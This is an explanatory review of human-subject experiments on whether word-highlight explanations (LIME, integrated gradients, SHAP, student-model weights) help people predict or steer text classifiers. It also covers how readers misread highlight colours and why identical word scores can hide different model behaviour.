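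Each group would need many more than 12 people. If each person saw 18 test texts and changed their answers as often as people in the LIME groups did, about 20 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. With a correlation of just 0.05 between each person's answers, which would be enough to undo the original result, each group would need about 40.

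## Does it help to let people edit the text and query the model?

In the experiments on film reviews and detectors, people studied fixed examples and could not change a word and run the model again. Arora and colleagues let people do this in their experiment on fake hotel reviews. People still predicted the classifiers' outputs only slightly better than chance, with or without highlights. But those who had seen a list of words that one classifier associates with each class became much better at changing its output.

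### Thirty reviews and a live classifier

The two classifiers were BERT and a linear model that used TF-IDF values. Arora and colleagues recruited 173 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the linear model, and one of them saw its word weights as highlights. Five groups worked with BERT. One of these had no explanations. The other four saw highlights from LIME, integrated gradients or a simpler model trained to imitate BERT, and one of the four also had a list of cue words.

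Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each training review, they did the following:

1. They read the review and guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake.
2. They saw the classifier's output and confidence and, outside the control groups, the highlights.
3. They edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that output. The output, confidence and highlights updated within seconds of each change.

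Editing stopped when the output flipped or three minutes had passed. Test reviews worked the same way, with live feedback but no highlights. A test review followed every two training reviews, instead of all the tests coming at the end, because Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

An edit had to leave the guest's experience of the hotel unchanged. People could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but not add "The staff was unfriendly". Arora and colleagues threw out submissions that rewrote most of a review or deleted half its words, and checked the rest by hand. They paid participants $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped output.

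People made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 texts. That is far more than the 16 examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test, although most of the 225 were near-copies of the same 30 reviews.

### Predictions stayed close to guessing

| Classifier and explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs flipped in training | Outputs flipped at test | Fall in confidence at test, in points |
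|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitator's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

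None of the explanations changed simulation accuracy significantly. Arora and colleagues estimated the differences with a regression that adjusts for which test reviews each person saw. LIME's estimated effect is zero, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points. This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than Hase and Bansal's result for text, where the interval reached +10.6. The imitator's weights raised accuracy most, by an estimated 3.4 points over the control group, with an interval from −2.0 to +8.8.

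These figures cover all 30 guesses, because people always guessed before any highlights appeared. The first guesses came before anyone had learned much. If a benefit grew steadily through the session, its average would be about half its final size, so even LIME's benefit might have reached several points by the end.

People who had learned nothing about BERT could have predicted its output about as well as the control group did. People correctly judge whether a review is fake about 60% of the time, and BERT does so about 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to BERT's, people who used their own judgments as predictions would agree with it on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of reviews. The control group agreed with it on 57.1%, despite having seen its output for all those edited texts. Every group could query its classifier, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what querying adds,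 but querying can't have improved people's predictions much.

Unfaithful explanations can't be the reason for the linear model's result. Its weights are the numbers it calculates with, whereas LIME and integrated gradients only summarise what BERT does. People who saw the weights still guessed only 54.5% of the linear model's outputs correctly, against 53.1% without them. Accurate word scores are evidently not enough if people have to learn many of them and add them up in their heads.

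### Asking questions about a table

Choosing which questions to ask helped people predict a model's output in an experiment with tabular data. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, asked people to predict whether a random forest would put someone's income above $50,000. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other picked questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and got answers in a chat window. In a final test without explanations, the group that picked questions predicted better (p = .004), though it did not rate its understanding any higher.

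The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows that a menu helped more than a report but not that either helped more than plain examples. Mindlin and colleagues also analysed only 107 of their 200 participants, excluding some because they justified a final prediction with an attribute the model did not use. That check came after the two groups had seen different displays, so it could have removed different kinds of people from each.

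Within the menu group, the people who improved most asked more often what would happen if a single attribute changed. Arora and colleagues' participants did something similar when they edited one word at a time. But income records, unlike hotel reviews, all have the same few features to learn about. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people could change the inputs freely. Mindlin and colleagues object that this experiment didn't measure what people could already predict by intuition, so its gains may not come from the explanations.

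### A linear student of BERT

The imitator in the table is a *student* model, trained to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher*, here BERT. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 hotel reviews downloaded from TripAdvisor, then trained a linear model to predict BERT's outputs. They didn't need labels showing which reviews were fake, because the student was trained to match BERT's outputs, including the wrong ones.

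For a review x, the student calculates

s(x) = b + Σ wⱼ · tⱼ(x)

where tⱼ(x) is the TF-IDF value of word j in the review, wⱼ is the word's weight and b is a constant. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. Its agreement on other reviews may be lower, since the same collection supplied its training data. The figure would also be less impressive if BERT had labelled most of those reviews "genuine", because a program that always answered "genuine" would then agree with it often too.

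LIME fits a new weighted sum for each review, but in the student a word has the same weight wherever it occurs. The student's weights describe a pattern across thousands of reviews, so they are a global explanation even when a display uses them to colour the words of one review. They can therefore be wrong about any particular review, and must be wrong about at least some of the 11.8% on which the student and BERT disagree.

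One group saw only these highlights. Another also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class. Participants saw neither the highlights nor the list during the test.

### What carried over to the test

Highlights made editing easier while they were on screen. With integrated gradients, people flipped 23.6% of BERT's outputs in training, compared with 15.0% in the control group. With the linear model's own weights, they flipped 36.7%, compared with 8.2% in the control group. Most of the advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed, leaving a gap of about one percentage point in each case. LIME's users flipped fewer outputs at test than the control group, 7.7% against 12.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

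People who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence slightly more at test. The paper's text reports this gain as 3.0 points with p < .05, and the abstract lists it among the findings. However, the regression table reports a gain of 2.9 points with only p < .1 and an interval from −0.2 to +6.0. Because that interval includes zero, it is safer not to treat the gain as established.

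The cue words had a much clearer effect. People who had seen them flipped 31.6% of BERT's outputs at test. After adjusting for which reviews people saw, their flip rate was 18.7 percentage points higher than the control group's (interval 10.8 to 26.6). Showing the student's weights without the list raised the flip rate by 7.3 points, but the interval runs from −0.8 to +15.4, so the evidence that the weights help on their own is weak.

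The list also gives people words to add, whereas highlights mark only words already in the review, which people can delete or replace. At test, 18.2% of people's insertions and 23.7% of their deletions contained a cue word. They must have remembered some of the list or written it down, which is easy to do when working at home. No group saw the list without the highlights, and none saw a list of random words, so the experiment doesn't show how much the highlights contributed.

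### People followed the highlights, even poor ones

Arora and colleagues also counted how often people edited the fifth of a review's words with the strongest highlights. If people had edited at random, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on these words. The table gives the actual percentages:

| Highlights | First deletion | First substitution | All deletions | All substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
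| Linear model's own weights | 48.5% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| LIME | 56.8% | 67.2% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 50.8% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Student's weights | 42.5% | 47.1% | 33.9% | 42.4% |

Comparing people's edits with random edits may overstate the effect of highlighting, because people may prefer to change words like "husband" over words like "the" even without highlights. A better baseline would be how often the control group edited the words that the other groups saw highlighted. Still, people's first edits were more likely than their later ones to change a strongly highlighted word, which suggests that they were paying attention to the highlights.

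LIME's users were the most likely to start with a highlighted word, but editing the words LIME chose lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those chosen by integrated gradients or the student. So LIME failed to help because its highlights were not very good, not because users ignored them.

### Why changing an output is easier than predicting it

Suppose someone knows only that the word "my" counts towards "fake" in a linear classifier of reviews. If a review contains "my", they can expect deleting it to lower the probability of "fake", whatever the other words contribute, because the direction of the change depends only on the sign of that word's weight. To predict the classifier's output, they need to know whether the other words together outweigh "my", which depends on the sum of all the weights in the review.

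A hypothetical classifier adds up 25 cues, each equally likely to count +1 or −1 in any review, and predicts "fake" if the total is above zero. A person predicts its output by adding up the cues they know, and tries to flip it by changing all of those cues to count against the current output.

| Cues known | Outputs predicted correctly | Outputs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
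| 5 | 66% | 74% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Knowing five cues instead of one improves prediction by only 8 points, which an experiment with 25 people per group could fail to detect. It also raises the share of flipped outputs by 58 points, a difference that would be hard to miss. This supports Arora and colleagues' reason for adding the editing task.

The calculation simplifies the real task, in which words have unequal weights, the editing rules forbid many changes, and BERT doesn't simply add up words. It also implies that people who know some cues should predict slightly better, but the group with cue words guessed only 55.7% of outputs correctly, slightly fewer than the control group. Perhaps they didn't think to use the list when guessing, or relied too heavily on whichever cue they noticed first.

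The editing task was also easier because people already knew the model's output when they started and could keep trying for three minutes with live feedback, whereas they had only one guess in the prediction task. The control group flipped 12.4% of BERT's outputs without an explanation, so trial and error must account for some of the success in every group, but it can't explain the difference between groups, since they all had the same feedback.

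### Is steering a model a way of understanding it?

Being able to change a model's output reliably is arguably a form of understanding, because people who can do it know something true about what causes the output. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) calls this "knowing how" *enabledness* and distinguishes it from *comprehension*, or "knowing that". Either can be shallow or deep. In one example, which uses a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles", someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, while someone with deep comprehension can also spot that the program will print "1 bottles".

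Under this scheme, swapping cue words in a hotel review looks like shallow enabledness. Mindlin and colleagues use the same scheme and class success in their final prediction test as deep enabledness, so prediction doesn't automatically count as comprehension. If they are right, steering a model and predicting it differ more in depth than in kind, and the people who had the cue words were already partway to predicting it.

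The opposing view is that people can learn to change the model's output without understanding why their edits work. Someone who has memorised 20 "genuine" words can insert them one by one until the output flips, and still not know what BERT will predict for the next review or when it is likely to be wrong.

Psychologists have found the same gap with much simpler systems. In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023) had people exchange emojis with a chatbot that chose between four possible messages by hidden rules, some partly random. After 45 exchanges, each person answered two-choice questions on one of three tasks: predicting the chatbot's next message, explaining it, or getting the chatbot to send a particular one. With the harder of two chatbots and the whole conversation visible, people were right 69% of the time when controlling it and 49% when predicting it,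 with chance at 50%. Tikhonov and DeDeo suggest that people controlled it with rules of thumb instead of a model of how it worked. They also caution that the free exchanges beforehand may have been better practice for control than for prediction.

Another of their experiments supports the first answer. They trained 210 people on one of the three tasks, with feedback, until they reached 65% accuracy, and then tested them on the other two without feedback. People trained to control the chatbot could also predict and explain its messages, while training in prediction or explanation carried over less well. So learning to control a model can help people predict it, if they practise until they control it well. Arora and colleagues' participants didn't have to reach a set accuracy, and even the best group failed to flip two thirds of the outputs at test. They were also working with BERT, which responds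 to far more than four messages.

The goal people are given may also matter. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* cites work by Vollmeyer and colleagues in which people with a narrow goal were less likely to explore an unfamiliar system systematically and learned less about its overall structure. Flipping one output in three minutes for a bonus is a narrow goal. People free to try out words across many reviews might have flipped fewer outputs but learned more about the classifier.

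Being able to steer a classifier's output by editing the text is enough for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier responds to mentions of family needs only to change those words and watch the output. The same method is enough for someone who wants their fake reviews to pass as genuine. But deciding whether to trust the classifier on a new review requires predicting its output, and the cue words gave no detectable help with that.

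Asking people to predict what each edit will do before they run it would help separate skill from trial and error. This small change would make the task counterfactual simulation on edits they choose themselves. Someone following a fixed procedure might correctly predict which way an edit moves the output, but only someone who knew how the cues combine could predict which edit would flip the output.

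## What do readers take highlighted words to mean?

People mostly read highlights as intended, taking a stronger colour to mean that the word was more important to the model. But the word's length, the colours around it and their own opinion of the word also affect their judgement. Highlights don't show why a word mattered, so people tend to supply their own reason, which can be wrong even when the score is right. This may partly explain why Arora and colleagues' participants predicted the linear classifier so poorly, although its highlights showed the exact weights it used.

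### Colours with no model behind them

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Red shading supposedly indicated how much each word had mattered to a sentiment classifier. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model.

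Schuff and colleagues in fact used no model and drew the shades at random, with a new set for each participant. A word's shade therefore had nothing to do with its length or meaning, so any effect of either on the ratings had to come from the reader.

They analysed the ratings with a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the person and the sentence

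Each f is a curve estimated from the data. If people used only the colour, every curve except f₁ would be flat. Colour did have by far the largest effect, but five other influences were also significant:

- *Word length.* Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The shading filled a box as wide as the word, so longer words had more red, which may explain the rise.
- *Sentence length.* Words got lower ratings in longer sentences, perhaps because people had no fixed idea of the darkest possible red and held back their highest ratings.
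- *Repeated exposure.* Ratings crept up over the session and were still rising after 150 sentences. People may have started cautiously to leave room for stronger colours.
- *Surrounding scores.* A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence were darker, even when its own shade stayed the same.
- *The word's own sentiment.* Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than nearly neutral words of the same shade.

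The last effect suggests that people partly answered an easier question: how important the word would be to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they saw no reason why a full stop would matter. Another rated "Best" 2 in "Best Electrician in Florence" because the other words were darker.

### "New" changes how people read "York"

Readers also group words into phrases, while most highlighting methods score each word separately. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of "New" affects how important people think "York" is. They asked 100 crowd workers the same rating question about 150 Wikipedia sentences, this time for a supposed fact-checking model. Of these workers, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values from a real model.

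With random scores, a medium-shaded word seemed more important when the word to its left was darker and the two formed a common phrase. A darker neighbour that was unrelated made the rated word seem less important. With SHAP values, the word on the right affected ratings within a phrase instead, and it could raise or lower them.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. In the experiment with random scores, the effect of unrelated words on the left was fairly clear (F = 1.50, p = .002). The effects of left-hand words within a phrase (F = 0.51, p = .038) and unrelated words on the right (F = 0.47, p = .049) only just reached significance, and right-hand words within a phrase had no detectable effect (p = .578). By comparison, the F statistic for the word's own colour was 581. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence, not how many rating points a neighbour adds or removes. Jacovi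 and colleagues describe the study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting.

Their experiment also repeated most of the earlier tests. Schuff and colleagues had already run two repeats of their own, one with 25 German speakers and one with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores. The table shows which influences were significant in each experiment:

| Influence | English reviews, random scores | German sentences, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia sentences, random scores |
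|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeated exposure | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the word's shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
| The word's own sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested |

Only word length mattered every time. The others may depend on the language, the task or the kind of text.

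### Corrected colours and bars

Schuff and colleagues tried to reduce these distortions by correcting the colours or by using bars instead. Each of the 60 participants in the integrated-gradients experiment saw 50 sentences in ordinary colours, 50 in corrected colours and 50 with bars.

To correct the colours, a program used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words step by step to reduce the predicted error. The bar display instead put a bar above each word. All the bars had the same width, regardless of word length, and stood in a frame that marked the lowest and highest possible scores.

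The bars removed the effect of word length, but the corrected colours only changed how word length distorted ratings. Ratings with the corrected colours stayed level through the session, but the evidence that this was an improvement is weaker, because repeated exposure had no significant effect with ordinary colours in this experiment either. Neither display removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues expected the bars to stop people from judging each word relative to the rest of its sentence, but people still did.

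None of these experiments asked people to predict what a model would do. Someone who rates "terrible" a 6 instead of a 5 may still make the same prediction. Misjudging a word's strength matters more when two words favour opposite predictions, as "funny" and "sucks" did in the film review, because the reader has to decide which has the stronger effect.

### Why would "problems" be a good sign?

A reader who interprets every colour correctly may still be puzzled by why a word has that colour. In Amazon reviews, "problems" is evidence of a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" is evidence of a negative review, because people mention fit mostly when a part did not fit.

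Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied such words with 300 people. They trained a simple classifier for each of five product categories on 200,000 reviews, then picked words with large weights but an unexpected or unclear direction. They left out words that made no significant difference to the classifier's performance, so the puzzling weights were not just accidents of the training data.

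Each participant judged four words. They said whether the word was evidence of a positive or negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The 50 people in the baseline group saw only the word. They got its direction right 50% of the time. In 25% of cases, they both got the direction right and said the system should treat the word as strong evidence. Neither rate is better than guessing.

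The other five groups, also of 50 people each, had one or two aids. One was a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. Another was a list of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it, and the third was a list of common phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for "minutes". The table shows where each group did significantly better than the baseline:

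| Aid | Direction | Direction and use as evidence | Plausible situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart nearly reveals the direction, so a correct answer to that question is weak evidence of understanding. People who had only the chart struggled to describe situations in which the word would have that meaning, and they did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than the baseline group did. Combining the chart with reviews or phrases improved all three opinions. No aid made people more confident in their answers.

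These participants saw words on their own, not highlighted in a review. Their results suggest that readers would often misjudge the direction of words like these when the highlights are a single colour, which doesn't show direction.

Knowing why a word is good evidence can also lead to a wrong prediction. These classifiers count words and ignore their order, so "problems" pushes the output towards positive in "nothing but problems" just as it does in "no problems". Someone who has learned from the phrases that the positive weight comes from "no problems" might expect the classifier to treat "nothing but problems" differently. The phrases explain only how the weight arose from the reviews, and the experiment did not test whether people mistake this for an explanation of how the classifier uses it.

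### Inventing a reason

The word "Chicago" is evidence that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake, apparently because people who invent a stay tend to give the hotel's full name. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) interviewed eight people to find out how readers interpret such cues. Before the interviews, participants judged four genuine and four fake reviews. They saw a classifier's output for each review, along with a warning that the classifier could be wrong. In the first phase, they saw highlighted words. In the second, each highlighted word came with a description of a language pattern, such as a tendency of fake reviews to mention prominent places and brands.

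With highlights alone, all eight participants were confused. They tried to work out why the classifier had picked those words, but their theories were often speculative and differed from person to person. When that failed, some ignored the highlights. Once they had the descriptions, all eight reasoned about patterns instead of single words, and seven accepted some patterns and rejected others. The sample is tiny, and the descriptions came second, so practice may have contributed to the change. Still, the first phase shows that people look for a reason behind a highlight instead of simply reading it as a number.

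Language models wrote the descriptions. They received 30 words that reliably separated genuine from fake reviews and suggested patterns that might explain why. These patterns contain some real information. When Qu, Guo and Wang added them to the instructions of four language models, the models' accuracy at spotting fake reviews rose by two to five percentage points.

But the classifier may not follow a pattern that is true of fake reviews. A classifier trained only on single words from Chicago reviews has learned that "Chicago" counts towards "fake", not that place names in general do. When the researchers also gave such a classifier scores for the patterns, its accuracy on hotels in three other cities rose from 74.0% to 77.9%, which suggests that the single words had not captured the patterns. A reader who trusts the description might expect the word-only classifier to react to "Houston"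 as it does to "Chicago", and would probably be wrong.

People may like a written reason even when it has nothing to do with the classifier. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 online shoppers to compare highlighted words with reasons written by ChatGPT for six product reviews. For one review, ChatGPT pointed out that the writer called the product both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. Participants favoured the written reasons, with scores of +1.31 for understandability, +1.22 for trust and +1.20 for help with the decision, on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better).

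The two formats explained different models. The highlights came from a fake-review classifier, whereas ChatGPT judged the reviews itself and wrote its reasons to match what ten people had said in interviews about how they spot fakes. The experiment also measured only opinions, which can mislead: LIME got high ratings from people who then predicted detectors less accurately. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, so the distinction between them may not mean much. The result is good evidence that shoppers prefer a readable reason to coloured words, but not that the reason helps them predict a model's behaviour.

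Highlighted words can improve people's decisions without helping them understand the classifier. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews and found that LIME highlights reliably improved people's decisions, but so did randomly highlighted words, which contain no information about the classifier.

### Do highlights expose a wrong output?

A reader who doesn't fully understand a model might still notice that it has highlighted something absurd and overrule it. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this with comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They first asked 54 people whether each comment was toxic. Another 480 people then guessed what share of the first group had said yes: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more.

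The main design varied whether participants saw the model's own estimate and whether they saw red highlights on the passages it classified as toxic, which made four groups of 80. Two more groups saw the estimate with a different kind of highlight. "Partial" highlights marked only the most toxic passage, and "keyword" highlights marked words that a separate, much simpler model classified as toxic in any context.

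Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that the model got wrong. It was right on only 37.5% of them, so people could not do well by copying it. The table shows how often people chose the right band, how often they guessed too low or too high, and how often they agreed with the model:

| What people saw | Right | Too low | Too high | Agreed with model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
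| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Estimate | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Estimate and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Estimate and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Estimate and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

Seeing the estimate made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights did not significantly change their accuracy or agreement, and the kind of highlight made no significant difference. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Highlights did save time, cancelling out the extra 1.7 seconds that seeing the estimate added.

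Highlights also changed the kind of mistake people made. Without the estimate, highlights raised the share of guesses that were too low from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = .004) and reduced the share that were too high from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = .034). With the estimate, the shifts were in the same direction but smaller and not significant.

Participants who saw highlights were less inclined to agree when the model labelled a comment toxic, but more inclined to agree when it labelled one harmless. The likely reason is that they questioned the words the model highlighted but took a lack of highlighting as a sign that the comment was harmless. This model highlights little or nothing when it classifies a comment as harmless, so a moderator who skims for highlighted words would miss the insults that the model missed.

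This experiment measured how well people judge comments, not how well they predict the model's estimate. Four of the six groups could see the estimate, so they didn't need to predict it. In the other two groups, highlights barely changed how often people's answers matched the hidden estimate (43.2% and 43.6%), which hints that highlights don't help people predict it. But those people were trying to match other readers, not the model.

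*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) also examined how people catch a model's mistakes. It found that feature-based explanations, a category that includes highlighted words, did not improve people's decisions and made them rely too much on the AI. Explanations based on similar examples worked better.

### What a new display could fix

A better display can help people read the scores accurately. Bars of equal width stop long words from looking more important. Using one scale for all texts and marking its maximum would give readers a fixed point of comparison, although people in Schuff and colleagues' experiment had one and still judged words relative to each other. A display could also show "no toxic words found" instead of leaving the text unmarked, so readers know the model may have missed something. To test any of these changes, researchers could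 show two groups the same scores in different displays and compare how well each group predicts the model's output on edited texts.

Two studies already give some reason to doubt that display problems explain most of the failures. Hase and Bansal showed students LIME's weights as numbers, and Schoenegger and colleagues showed participants the weights in a bar chart. Neither format gives long words more colour, yet LIME did not clearly help either group predict a text classifier's outputs.

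A display can't show information that the scores lack. Marking "problems" with a bar or a colour doesn't show whether the word would have the same effect in a complaint. To learn that, people need a different or additional explanation, such as the list of global cue words that helped Arora and colleagues' participants change BERT's output. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to prevent people from inferring things that a single explanation does not convey.

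The added explanation must be true of the model as well as easy to understand. Before telling readers that a classifier reacts to place names, a designer could replace "Chicago" with "Houston" in a few hundred reviews and check whether the outputs change.

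## Why can a correct explanation of one text fail on the next?

Word scores condense a model's responses to many altered copies of a text, and models that behave quite differently can get the same scores. A reader can therefore understand accurate scores perfectly and still not know how the model will respond when one of the words is removed. The next text will also contain words that have no score, and methods such as LIME calculate their scores from copies that barely resemble real text.

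### Two models, one set of scores

Suppose two very simple classifiers output 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Model A outputs 1 only if the review contains both "warm" and "clever", while Model B outputs 1 if it contains either word. Both models ignore every other word, and both classify the review "Warm and clever" as positive.

If we delete missing words, a word's Shapley value is its effect on the output, averaged over the two orders in which the words can be added. In model A, adding "warm" to an empty text does nothing, because "clever" is still missing, but adding it when "clever" is already there raises the output from 0 to 1. Its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In model B, adding "warm" to an empty text raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding it when "clever" is already there does nothing, because the output is already 1. Its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.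 The two words play identical roles, so "clever" also gets 0.5 in both models.

Fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, produces the same scores if all four copies count equally:

| Words present | Model A | Weighted sum for A | Model B | Weighted sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" and "clever" | 1 | −0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 |
| "warm" only | 0 | −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
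| "clever" only | 0 | −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each word's slope is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. Every slope is 0.5 in both models (0.5 − 0 for model A and 1 − 0.5 for model B). Only the intercepts differ, at −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B.

Deleting "warm" changes model A's output to negative but leaves model B's unchanged. Model A also classifies a new review, "Clever but far too long", as negative, while model B classifies it as positive. Highlights would show "warm" and "clever" in the same shade of green for both models, so a reader could not tell from them which output each model would give in either case.

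The intercept would distinguish the two models here. With one word removed, the weighted sum is 0.25 for model A and 0.75 for model B, on opposite sides of 0.5. But highlights usually leave out the intercept, and SHAP's starting value can't replace it, because that value is the output for an empty text, which is 0 in both models.

LIME's closeness weights do separate the two models slightly. For a long review at the default kernel width, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply scores of about 0.63 for each word in model A and 0.37 for each word in model B. With a very wide kernel, all four scores return to 0.5. A reader would have to know this to interpret a slightly paler green. Even then, the 0.37 would be misleading, because deleting one word from the review has no effect on model B.

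### Necessary words and sufficient words

A word is *necessary* for an output if removing it changes the output. It is *sufficient* if keeping it preserves the output, whatever happens to the other words. In "Warm and clever", each adjective is necessary but not sufficient for model A's output, and sufficient but not necessary for model B's. A single importance score does not distinguish between these properties.

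Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "I hate women". For a perfect detector of hate speech, "women" should be close to necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should be far from sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. They propose giving each word two scores, both of them probabilities over texts close to the original:

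- *Necessity*: among nearby texts that contain the word and have the original output, how often does changing the word change the output?
- *Sufficiency*: among nearby texts that lack the word and have a different output, how often does putting the word in produce the original output?

If the four copies of "Warm and clever" are the nearby texts and all count equally, "warm" has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5 in model A. In model B it has a necessity of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 1. Two numbers per word therefore distinguish the models, although one number did not.

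Balkır and colleagues then used scores from some texts to explain a classifier's errors on others, which is close to the forecasting problem. They calculated necessity and sufficiency scores for words naming groups of people in plainly hateful sentences. They expected a classifier with high sufficiency for such words to wrongly flag harmless sentences like "I live with two [IDENTITY]", with a group's name in the gap. If necessity was low, they expected it to flag abuse aimed at things, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". They report that different values of the two scores were associated with different kinds of false alarm. The researchers made this connection themselves, so untrained readers might not manage it.

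Could a cleverer choice of single scores avoid the problem? You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove that for some models it could not. They start from an empty input, add a set of features, and compare the change in output with the sum of those features' scores. The gap is the insertion error. If "warm" scores a and "clever" scores b, the errors for model A add up to

|0 − a| + |0 − b| + |1 − a − b|

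This total is never below 1. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 reach that minimum, but so do 0 and 0. For model B, the total is |1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|, and its minimum is also 1.

The theorem concerns a larger model, which counts how many of two overlapping groups of features are complete. You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for growing numbers of features and found that it rises exponentially. Some of that rise occurs because the total covers every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so the result doesn't show that a typical prediction gets exponentially worse.

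Scoring groups of words eliminates the error. Model A needs one group, "warm" and "clever" together, with a score of 1. Model B needs three: +1 for "warm", +1 for "clever", and −1 for the pair, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. You et al. prove that this approach works for any model that can be written as a sum of products of features, with at most one group per product. But a real neural network might need far more groups than anyone could read.

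### Two film reviews from the prediction test

Hase and Bansal describe one edited review on which explanations seemed to help and one on which they did not. In the first, the "funny moment or two" review, the model's output stayed positive when "bothers" replaced "sucks". Students gave three correct answers out of six about the edited version before seeing explanations, and five out of six after seeing LIME or Prototype explanations.

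LIME's scores for "funny" and "moment", plus the intercept, came to 1.04, and "sucks" subtracted only 0.23. LIME gave "bothers" no score, but the word would have had to subtract more than twice as much as "sucks" to bring the total below 0.5.

The other review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", was classified as positive. The edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", was classified as negative. After students saw explanations, only seven of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on their earlier answers.

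The flip could not be predicted from LIME's explanation. The intercept was 0.91, and each of the five words had a weight below 0.04 in absolute value. The edit changed three of those words, but removing all five would still have left a total of 0.91, which is firmly positive.

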